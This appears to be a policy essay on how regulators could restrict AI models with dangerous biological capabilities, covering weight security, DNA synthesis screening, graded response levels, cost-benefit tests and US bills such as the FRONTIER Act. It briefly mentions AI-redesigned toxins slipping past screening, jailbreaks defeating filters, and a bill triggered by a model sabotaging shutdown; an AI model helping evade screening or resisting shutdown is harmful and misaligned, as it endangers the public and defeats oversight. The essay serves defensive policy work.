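A limit on how fast data can leave a company's systems, like the one in Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, does much less to protect small models, and many specialised biological models are small. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could copy a 20-gigabyte model in 33 minutes.

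A company may need months to introduce a full set of controls against theft of a model's weights, and it can't reverse a theft, so it has to start before it finds a dangerous capability. It can relax the controls later. They will barely affect scientists who only want to use the model. Scientists who want to study or adapt the weights will find their work harder, or impossible if the company keeps private weights it had planned to publish.

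### Delay, withdrawal and a halt to training

Delaying a release takes effect immediately, and the developer can end the delay at any time. The delay keeps the public from misusing the model, although staff could still misuse it and outsiders could still steal it. The model will be just as dangerous when the delay ends unless somebody uses the time to improve the defences.

A regulator could delay a model's release so that DNA companies can first test their screening software against it and fix any weaknesses. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 is a good example of how such a delay can help. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that researchers including Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, used AI to redesign toxic proteins so that the software might miss them. They ran the tests on computers and didn't show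 that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies distributed fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

Delaying a model's release keeps a better tool from biologists, but withdrawing a model after release is harder on them because it interrupts work already under way. A developer that hosts its model can switch it off within hours and restore it as quickly, but can't disable copies on other people's computers or undo help the model has already given. When Fable 5 went offline in June, some customers moved to rivals, whose safeguards may have been weaker. A company could reduce the disruption by withdrawing a single ability, as Anthropic did with frontier biology in the public version of Fable 5.

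Halting training is the most severe remedy. It prevents the creation of a more capable version that could be misused or stolen. The developer can save the model and resume training later, but loses time and money. The existing version remains as capable as before, and could become more capable if someone connects it to biological software.

Halting training would also delay the next model's other uses, such as mathematics and cancer research. No developer seems to have publicly halted training because of a biological finding, so the benefits can't be judged from past cases. A developer could halt only further training in biology, but general training in reasoning can also make a model better at biology.

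### Screening orders for DNA

None of these measures stops someone who already has a model that nobody controls. But that person may still have to buy synthetic DNA, which Christine Wormuth of NTI describes as the point where digital ideas become physical.

*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, published in June 2026 by the Washington think tank IFP, calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene because an order reveals both the sequence and the customer. The supplier compares the sequence with those from dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the buyer is. It can refuse or report a suspicious order before shipping anything.

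Most suppliers belong to an international consortium whose members promise to make both checks, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. But membership is voluntary, false alarms require expensive human review, and no supplier sees what a customer has ordered elsewhere.

The US government has tied research funding to screening since 2024, under the policy described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes:

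- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, using a system that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years or more.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
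- Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The rules take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027. NIST itself will also test the screening systems and suppliers, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

Biosecurity experts have given the policy qualified praise, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worries that NIST has much to do quickly and no assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that the policy covers only federally funded researchers and exempts short sequences, and he expects it to create a lot of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins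 notes that the rules for machines apply only to new ones, and that manufacturers don't have to replace or buy back those already in use.

Congress could close the largest of these gaps by passing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in January 2026, and it has support from both parties, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene-synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, the legal news site Mondaq reports. The department would have a year after enactment to issue the rules, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket.

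The House of Representatives has a similar bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two early in its next term. Neither appears to have passed by early December. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Even a law passed in spring 2027 might not produce binding rules until 2028.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their access to the US market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening.

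### How reliable can screening become?

Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those recognised the sequence, 72 per cent would catch a dangerous order and 28 per cent would miss it. Buyers seeking dangerous sequences could order from the 28 per cent if they knew which suppliers those were, which is why Monrad and colleagues also want to make it hard for such buyers to find out.

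Monrad and colleagues advocate screening but concede that checks on gene-length orders are no longer enough on their own. Laboratory methods have improved, and AI agents may be able to evade many current checks. Monrad and colleagues also accept that screening could one day become less reliable than they had hoped.

The defences are improving too. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have developed a tool that assesses the pieces of a synthetic DNA order together instead of one by one. It separated disguised toxin sequences from harmless ones without error in their test data, according to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*. The result is impressive, but the tool looks for known toxins, and real orders will be more varied than the test data. Somebody also has to keep paying for updates, as the Hindustan Times article stresses.

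### Models or materials?

The case for controlling materials before models is strong. Checking DNA orders works no matter which AI model the buyer used, if any, and it leaves chatbots free to answer students' questions. The field is also neglected, so a modest amount of money could make a large difference. IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security.

In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also jointly called for laws to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons. AI companies have a commercial reason to prefer laws that place the burden on DNA suppliers, but the argument for screening doesn't depend on their support.

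Gronvall objects that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. A policy focused on synthesis leaves those routes open. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on other physical controls, covering contract laboratories, automated laboratories and supplies of live pathogens. Automated laboratories may become more important as AI learns to use them. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one and cut the cost of making a test protein by about 40 per cent, although people still had to keep the laboratory running.

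An AI model can also weaken DNA screening. Suppose that model safeguards deny useful help to 90 per cent of would-be attackers, and that DNA screening, working independently, stops 72 per cent of the rest. Then 2.8 per cent get past both. If the model is unguarded, 28 per cent get past screening. If it also helps them disguise their orders, screening might catch only 40 per cent and let 60 per cent through. They would all still have to do the laboratory work, but the example shows why DNA screening can't replace controls on models.

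The layers also cover different failures. Refusals can stop a novice long before they are ready to order materials. Monitoring may reveal a plan that no single DNA supplier could detect, and a supplier may catch a customer using an unmonitored model. The Frontier Model Forum treats measures in wider society as a complement to technical safeguards, and Steph Guerra argues for layered defences in a RAND webinar (2026).

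A government with little money should probably strengthen DNA screening first, because it works against the widest range of attackers. Among model safeguards, it should prioritize those that stop a model from helping people evade that screening. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural epidemic as well as a deliberate one.

In the table, the times are rough estimates for an organisation that hasn't prepared the measure in advance.

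| Remedy | What it mainly stops | What defeats it | Time to take effect | Can it be reversed? | Cost to legitimate researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Open requests from ordinary users | Jailbreaks and persistence | Days to weeks | Easily | Refused harmless questions |
| Account monitoring | Repeated misuse from one account | New accounts or another model | Weeks to set up; minutes to suspend a user | Yes, but not advice already given | Less privacy, mistaken suspensions |
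| Managed access | Anonymous use of the strongest abilities | Dishonest insiders, stolen accounts | Weeks to months | Easily | Paperwork, and exclusion of some researchers |
| Removing data or knowledge | Extraction by jailbreak, even after theft | Further training, or supplying the missing material | Weeks for unlearning; months for retraining | Only with more training | Loss of useful knowledge for everyone |
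| Protecting the weights | Theft of the model | Insiders and well-resourced governments | Months | Controls can be relaxed; a theft can't be undone | Low for users, high for those who need the weights |
| Delayed release | Public misuse during the delay | Theft, internal misuse, or a rival's similar model | Immediate | Easily | Later access to a better tool |
| Withdrawal | Further use of a hosted model | Existing copies and other models | Hours | Easily, if hosted | Sudden interruption of work |
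| Halt to training | New abilities from further training | New tools, or rivals that continue | Immediate | Yes, with lost time | Delays to research in every field |
| DNA screening | Purchases of dangerous sequences, whichever model the buyer used | Unscreened suppliers, disguised orders and other sources of material | Almost a year under the new US policy | Yes, by changing the rules | Identity checks, delayed orders and administration |

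## How should the response be matched to the finding?

A filter disrupts biologists' work much less than withdrawing the model does, so a regulator needs a way to decide which response a test result justifies. A law can fix the response in advance, or officials can judge each case individually. Developers' own policies mostly take the first approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists thresholds tied to new safeguards among the features that twelve of these policies share. The emergency powers proposed in Congress rely more on officials' judgement.

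### Fixed in advance or judged case by case

With a fixed response, the developer knows in advance what it will have to do if a test goes badly, and can build the safeguards while the model is still in training. Officials don't have to improvise a remedy within a day, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. A rule is also harder to bend for a favoured company if legislators wrote it before anyone knew whose model it would affect.

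But legislators may not know enough to write the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework because its tests for severe risks and its certified assessors depend on methods and institutions that don't yet exist. A fixed rule would also impose restrictions after every false alarm.

An official who judges each case can consider things a score leaves out, such as who uses the model and whether a competitor's model already offers the same help. But two officials may treat the same result differently, and developers will lobby whoever makes the decision.

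The standards for using emergency powers over AI models can be vague. On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bill they are still drafting. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post from Bureau of AI, points out that the summaries of this proposal and a similar Californian one don't specify how much evidence would be enough to use the power.

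Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one ability before resorting to a shutdown, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The triggers include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

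But the incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports, so a biological evaluation that found a capability of concern would not be enough for an order. An incident in which a model simply did what an attacker asked might not count either, since most of the listed triggers are about models escaping human control.

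The best compromise is probably to fix the procedure and a default response, and to let officials depart from the default if they publish their reasons. The scheme would need:

- graded levels, so that a weak sign and a confirmed danger get different treatment
- the evidence that puts a model in each level, including how hard testers must try
- a named response for each level
- deadlines for the agency as well as the developer
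- a provisional measure while testers check the facts
- an appeal to someone who didn't make the decision
- a test for lifting the restriction, written before anyone imposes one

The provisional measure should lapse if the agency misses its deadline. Otherwise the agency has little reason to hurry, because the public would blame it for an epidemic but would hardly notice a delay.

### A hazard scale without levels

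*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from late 2026, proposes a common hazard scale for AI that would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each level. They would publish the levels within six months. Nothing in the document connects it with Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, who don't mention a hazard scale in their announcement of the SAFE AI Act.

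The document would leave the hardest part, defining the levels, to the agencies. It also has no deadline for responding to a finding, no appeal process, and no test for lifting a restriction.

The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by the harm that an uncontrolled release of their radioactive material could do, on or off the site. AI evaluators could similarly rate a model by the harm it could do without safeguards, then decide what protection that rating requires.

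But uplift has no unit of measurement, whereas an inspector can measure radioactive material and look up how dangerous that quantity is. Even the largest laboratory trial of novices couldn't establish whether the models had helped. The framework would also have agencies test the levels against real incidents, which should work better for hacking than for biology, where there are hardly any incidents.

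### Laboratory biosafety levels

The framework is also modelled on the four biosafety levels that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and students can handle them on an open bench. Level 4 is for the most dangerous microbes, which often have no vaccine or treatment, and staff handle them in sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply. Each level has its own list of equipment, building features and working practices. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this system.

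The lists are the most useful part for AI, because a laboratory that knows its level also knows what to do. The level depends on the work as well as the microbe, since some procedures are more likely than others to infect someone. Similarly, a model could belong at one level as a plain chatbot and at a higher one when a developer connects it to a laboratory robot.

However, biosafety levels mainly protect staff and the public from accidents, and they are designed for laboratories whose staff want to follow the rules. AI safeguards have to withstand users who are trying to defeat them. An update also changes a model much more than a microbe changes from one month to the next.

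### Select agents and dual-use research

The US select-agent rules cover a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. A laboratory must register before it can keep one, and the FBI screens the people who will have access. The laboratory must also accept inspections and report any theft, loss or release, and the government can suspend its registration.

Managed access to AI models could borrow most of this. The rules also include a good way to end a restriction. A scientist can ask the government to exclude a weakened strain by showing that it doesn't pose a severe threat, but the strain loses its exclusion if someone restores its ability to cause disease. A regulator could exempt a model on the same terms, so that the restriction would return if further training restored the capability.

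A list of dangerous organisms is a poor template for handling AI capabilities, because a laboratory can usually find out whether a sample contains a listed organism, whereas an AI model can have a capability to varying degrees.

Dual-use research rules apply to planned experiments. Under the US policy of May 2024, the scientist first assesses whether a project falls into a category of concern. A committee at the institution checks the assessment and helps write a plan to reduce the risks. The plan goes to the funding agency. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

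An AI regulator could use similar plans, which match precautions to the project and can change if results are unexpected. But the main penalty is losing federal research money, which matters much less to a large AI company than to a university. The first assessment also comes from the person who wants to do the work, as it does when developers test their own models.

Restrictions on AI models and biosafety oversight of research could reinforce each other. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to ensure that NIH's modernisation of its biosafety oversight covers the use of AI to design biological agents and toxins. An institution could then review a risky project even if nobody had restricted the model it used.

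### Drug recalls

Product recalls are the closest match for a model already on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each recall into one of three classes, based on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm. Class III covers faults that are unlikely to hurt anyone.

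A regulator could restrict one version of a model and leave the others on sale, just as a drug company can recall one faulty batch and keep selling the rest. The FDA ends a recall once the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product.

For most drugs, the FDA can only request a recall, but companies usually agree because the agency can also seize products or go to court. A named response might work for AI without a direct order if the regulator had similar powers.

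The comparison with drug recalls fails when it comes to finding the fault. A company can check a suspect batch of a drug against the approved specification, but there is no agreed specification for a safe AI model. Recalls also often begin with reports of patients falling ill, and an AI regulator should not wait for the equivalent, which would be an outbreak.

### Who has to prove what?

Before a new drug goes on sale, its maker has to show that it is safe and effective. For many other products, a regulator that wants to stop a sale has to show that something is wrong. Who bears the burden of proof is especially important for AI because so many biological evaluations give ambiguous results. A model with ambiguous results stays off the market if the developer must show safety, but goes on sale if the regulator must show danger.

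Proposals in Washington differ widely in what they would require of developers. Representative Pramila Jayapal would make developers of high-risk systems demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable (Reuters, in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

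Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, citing Politico, reports that a draft bill from Anthropic would require officials to get a judge's order to suspend a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm above roughly the same threshold as in California's SB 53 (50 casualties or $1 billion in damage).

A standard of "imminent" danger fits biology poorly. Someone who gets dangerous help from a model may still need months of laboratory work, so by the time the danger looks imminent, they may have received that help long ago. An evaluator who found a serious capability but knew of no attacker would struggle to show that the danger was imminent.

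An Anthropic spokesperson said the company has advocated these policies since June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined principles that would put more of the burden on developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the principles include risk assessments before training and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further.

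It makes sense to ask developers for evidence of safety, because they have the model, the usage records and the staff who know it best. But nobody can prove that a model will never help an attacker, so a law that required such proof would ban every model. Drug regulators accept evidence from trials, even though an approved drug may still harm some patients. An AI law could similarly define adequate evidence as passing specified tests, carried out with a specified amount of effort.

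The burden of proof could also shift as evidence accumulates. The agency should need only reasonable grounds, such as a high score on a screen, to impose a short provisional restriction. To keep the restriction in place, it should have to show that the capability is probably real. The developer should then have to show that its safeguards are good enough before the agency lifts the restriction. If a developer refuses access or tests carelessly, the agency should resolve doubts against the developer, which would otherwise benefit from keeping the evidence ambiguous.

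### When is a restriction worth its cost?

A restriction is justified when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

A restriction is worth its cost when *pH* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the finding is real, *H* is the expected harm the restriction would avoid if it is, and *C* is the cost of restricting. Suppose *p* is one half, and a 30-day restriction would cost $200 million in lost sales and interrupted work. *H* would then have to exceed $400 million. If a second test raised *p* to 0.9, the threshold would fall to about $222 million.

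*H* is much smaller than the damage an epidemic would do, because most dangerous capabilities will never lead to one and no restriction stops every attacker. Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, help from the model during those 30 days would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to one, and the restriction would halve that chance. *H* is then $500 million, and the restriction is justified. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, *H* would be only $50 million, and the restriction would cost far too much. Nobody can currently estimate that chance to within a factor of ten.

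The rule can also approve a response that is stronger than necessary. Suppose that a real finding would lead to $500 million of expected harm if nobody acted, and *p* is again one half:

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | *p* × *H* | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | $10 million | 80% | $200 million | $190 million |
| Withdrawal | $200 million | 95% | $237.5 million | $37.5 million |

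Both responses pass, but withdrawal costs $190 million more than the filter and prevents only $37.5 million more in expected harm. A regulator should therefore compare each response with the next milder one, as well as with doing nothing.

The rule works less well for harms that are unlikely but very large. If someone estimates the harm as large enough, even a one-in-a-million chance can justify restricting almost any model indefinitely. Opponents of restrictions can use the same reasoning by claiming that the model might discover a treatment that saves millions of lives. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two sceptics of technological doom, recommends scrutinising the mathematics behind seemingly precise estimates and examining how a catastrophe could actually happen.

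The rule may also be too lenient, because it treats a certain loss of $1 million as equal to a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion. A society can easily absorb the first loss and learn from it, but might not recover from the second. People buy fire insurance for a similar reason, even though the average customer pays in more than they get back.

The law could therefore require testers to describe a plausible route from the capability to an epidemic and identify the steps the model makes easier. METR's sample safety framework for developers already combines this kind of threat modelling with test results and the scale and probability of harm. If the route is plausible and the harm could be enormous, officials could impose a restriction even if it narrowly fails the rule. They should have to set an end date for the restriction and produce new evidence to renew it.

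### One model, four levels

A four-level scheme might look like this:

| Level | Evidence | Default response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine | Screen score below the trigger | Normal release | Next test within six months |
| 2. Unclear | Screen score above the trigger, or testers disagree | Provisional filter on the whole subject; weights stay private | Filter within two working days; second test within 21 days |
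| 3. Confirmed | A different kind of test also passes its threshold | Subject reserved for vetted users until the safeguards pass a test | Agency decides within ten working days |
| 4. Unprotected | Confirmed capability, and ordinary users can get past the safeguards | Withdrawal of the capability, or of the whole model if the developer can't separate it | 24 hours |

Suppose a developer is about to release a new version of its chatbot, which runs only on the developer's servers. A written screen tests whether the chatbot helps novices with laboratory virology. The trigger is a score ten points above that of the last version studied in depth, and the new version scores twelve points above it. The developer suspects that some questions leaked into the training data, which would inflate the score. The agency can't rule this out, so it puts the model in Level 2.

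Two working days later, the developer has a broad filter on laboratory virology in place and releases the rest of the model on schedule. The filter costs $15 million over 30 days. Suppose the finding has an even chance of being real. The filter is then worth its cost if it would avoid more than $30 million of expected harm should the finding be real. Delaying the whole model would cost $200 million, so the delay would have to avoid more than $400 million.

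The agency keeps a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready, so it can run a short trial with harmless microbes and a version of the model without safeguards. On day 21, it reports that 24 of 40 novices with the model completed the task, compared with 12 of 40 who had only the internet. The difference of 30 percentage points exceeds the threshold of 20. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be as low as 9 points, so the agency puts the probability that the finding is real at 90 per cent. If the groups had done equally well, the developer could have removed the filter that day, after spending about $10 million on a false alarm.

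The agency moves the model to Level 3, and only vetted researchers can now use it for laboratory virology. The developer appeals, arguing that the restriction prevents no harm because a rival's model gives the same help. If that is true, *H* is close to zero. But nobody has properly tested the rival's model, so the appeal panel keeps the restriction and gives the agency 21 days to test it. If the rival's model has the same capability, the agency can restrict both.

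Meanwhile, testers try to get past the filter. If published jailbreaks worked, the model would move to Level 4 and the developer would have 24 hours to switch off the capability. The filter holds, but it also refuses 30 per cent of harmless biology questions.

By day 90, the developer has made a narrower filter and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Under the scheme, the restriction can be lifted only if the public version refuses at least 99 per cent of high-risk requests that the developer hasn't seen and withstands a week of attempts by trained testers. The model refuses 298 of 300 requests, and the testers get nothing useful.

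The agency lifts the restriction on day 100. Students can ask about ordinary laboratory virology again, and the model now refuses only 4 per cent of harmless biology questions. The model stays in Level 3 because it still has the capability, and the agency tests the public version every month. The restriction returns if the refusal rate on high-risk requests falls below 99 per cent in two consecutive tests, or if the developer trains the model further and releases it without a new evaluation.

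## Who should enforce the rules?

In the four-level example, one agency ran the laboratory trial, restricted the chatbot and later lifted the restriction. A legislature could instead divide the work among several bodies. Someone has to set the standard, test models against it, order a remedy when a model falls short, and review that order if the developer objects.

Assessing whether a model is dangerous and deciding what should follow require different expertise. A virologist can assess whether a chatbot helps novices do dangerous biological work, but has no special insight into whether it is fair to take a company's main product off the market. A judge is used to questions of fairness but may struggle with the experimental results. Dividing the jobs adds time at each handover, but it also helps to correct mistakes, because an agency that has announced a dangerous finding will be reluctant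 to admit that its test was wrong.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers fall into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

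| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, with the results of its risk assessments; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; register with the government |
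| Very large | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in the same period | Hire a licensed IVO to assess their safety measures continuously |

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training let a company build a dangerous model with less computation, only Congress could bring that company under the law.

The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. These could include a minimum effort for biological tests, which California's law lacks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a new violation, so a 30-day violation could bring fines of up to $30 million. That would be just enough to deter a developer from running the weak test in the earlier example if inspectors caught half of all offenders.

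### What the IVO does

To get a federal licence, an IVO would have to submit its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary could form expert panels on particular risks to advise on licences, so virologists could examine an IVO's biological methods before it used them. An IVO could also subcontract the biological work to specialists but would remain responsible for it.

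The developer would have to give the IVO access to its records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not soften it first. If the report recommended repairs, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate.

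But the bill doesn't expressly penalise a developer that leaves the fault unrepaired. The Under Secretary's regulations could require some repairs. Without such a rule, an IVO that found a weakness like the one in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals could recommend retraining the model, and the developer could reply that its filters were good enough. The developer also wouldn't have to wait for the IVO's approval before releasing a model.

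In these reports, an IVO has to judge whether a developer's protections are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. But estimates of that risk are so rough that two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The Under Secretary could make their work more consistent by specifying tests and thresholds for biology.

### From a finding to an emergency order

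An IVO that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk includes a model giving someone help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available, if the resulting harm could exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in California's law.

The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies the word to the risk rather than the harm. A model that gives strangers serious help with a pathogen would therefore pose an imminent risk, even if no attack was close. A court might still read the word more narrowly.

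The Secretary could suspend a model or restrict part of it, for particular users or purposes. An order could therefore reserve laboratory virology for vetted researchers and leave everything else on sale. Suppose an IVO makes its finding on 1 March, and the Secretary acts as soon as the referral arrives three days later:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 March | The Secretary issues a provisional order, without warning the developer if the risk is too urgent |
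| 14 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 13 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide the outcome, if the request came on 14 March |
| 17 April | The Secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional order would lapse |
| 16 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

Each order would have to list the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Anthropic had no such list when it lost Fable 5. Violating an order could cost a developer $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

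The bill does more to speed up enforcement than to protect due process. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The order against Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so a similar one could begin and end without a judge reviewing whether the evidence supported it. The developer could get a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to produce adequate evidence, but the Secretary would also make the final decision.

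### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has proposed letting a judge decide whether to suspend a model. On 16 October the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Business Today, citing Politico, reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and that no other federal body could halt one on its own.

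The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in several ways. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers would publish safety frameworks and could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

Anthropic's draft would count only cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that evade their developers' control as emergencies, while the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For a biological finding, the more important difference is how close the danger must be. Anthropic's draft requires a "foreseeable and imminent danger" and apparently lacks the House bill's broader definition of "imminent", so a dangerous test result alone might not persuade the judge.

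Requiring a judge's approval would be a strong protection against political misuse, since federal judges have lifetime appointments and don't answer to the commerce secretary. It need not be very slow, because federal courts can act within a day in an emergency. But officials would first have to prepare a case, and the judge would have to assess a technical dispute under great time pressure.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models harder to suspend, but it has also asked for binding rules that would cost it money. In June, it proposed compulsory testing, at least one independent evaluator per developer, and fines linked to worldwide revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, also makes a case for limiting the government's discretion. It argues that the order against Fable 5 abruptly created a de facto licensing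 system, and that Congress urgently needs to pass a law on such risks.

The choice between an official and a judge has also delayed a bill in the Senate. Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, have been drafting the bill, which Cruz described as addressing catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, according to Semafor. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reports that disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The company wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models.

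A compromise would let the Commerce Secretary act at once but require a judge's approval within two weeks. Federal courts have a similar rule for restraining orders, which normally expire after 14 days if the judge issued them without hearing the other side. The judge could appoint an independent biologist to explain the evidence. A dangerous model would go offline quickly, and a company with a good defence would lose two weeks of sales instead of six.

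### Examiners, Homeland Security and NIST

Other proposals rely more on public employees. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which also contains the hazard scale, would place teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to models and facilities, and would check safeguards while a model was being built. The document compares them to the examiners who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants.

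An embedded examiner could notice that a company had cut its biological testing from three weeks to five days, long before an IVO's six-monthly report. But examiners who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see problems as the company does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant, and an AI agency could do the same. The framework doesn't specify whether examiners could order a repair or only report the problem.

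The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Developers would also have to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill is a poor way to enforce biological evaluations because an order must follow an actual incident. It would also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency power the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress wanted both powers, it would have to amend one of the bills to specify how they work together.

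Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October under which NIST would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including through biological threats. Government and independent experts would test models continuously. MeriTalk reports that auditors would check, before a model's release, whether its developer had met federal safeguards. This would close a gap in the FRONTIER Act, under which an IVO might first report on a model months after its launch. But the published outline doesn't identify who could stop the release of a model that failed its audit.

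Several other members of Congress have their own plans. Crowell & Moring list a proposal by Senator Mark Warner for NIST to lead the testing and verification of models, and one by Representative Josh Gottheimer for NIST to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal agency to protect the public. A new agency could combine skills now scattered across the government, but it would need years to recruit staff and earn the trust of the intelligence services.

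| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can order a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Licensed IVOs, hired by developers | Commerce Secretary, with later review by a court |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress sets the emergency threshold; developers write their own frameworks | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
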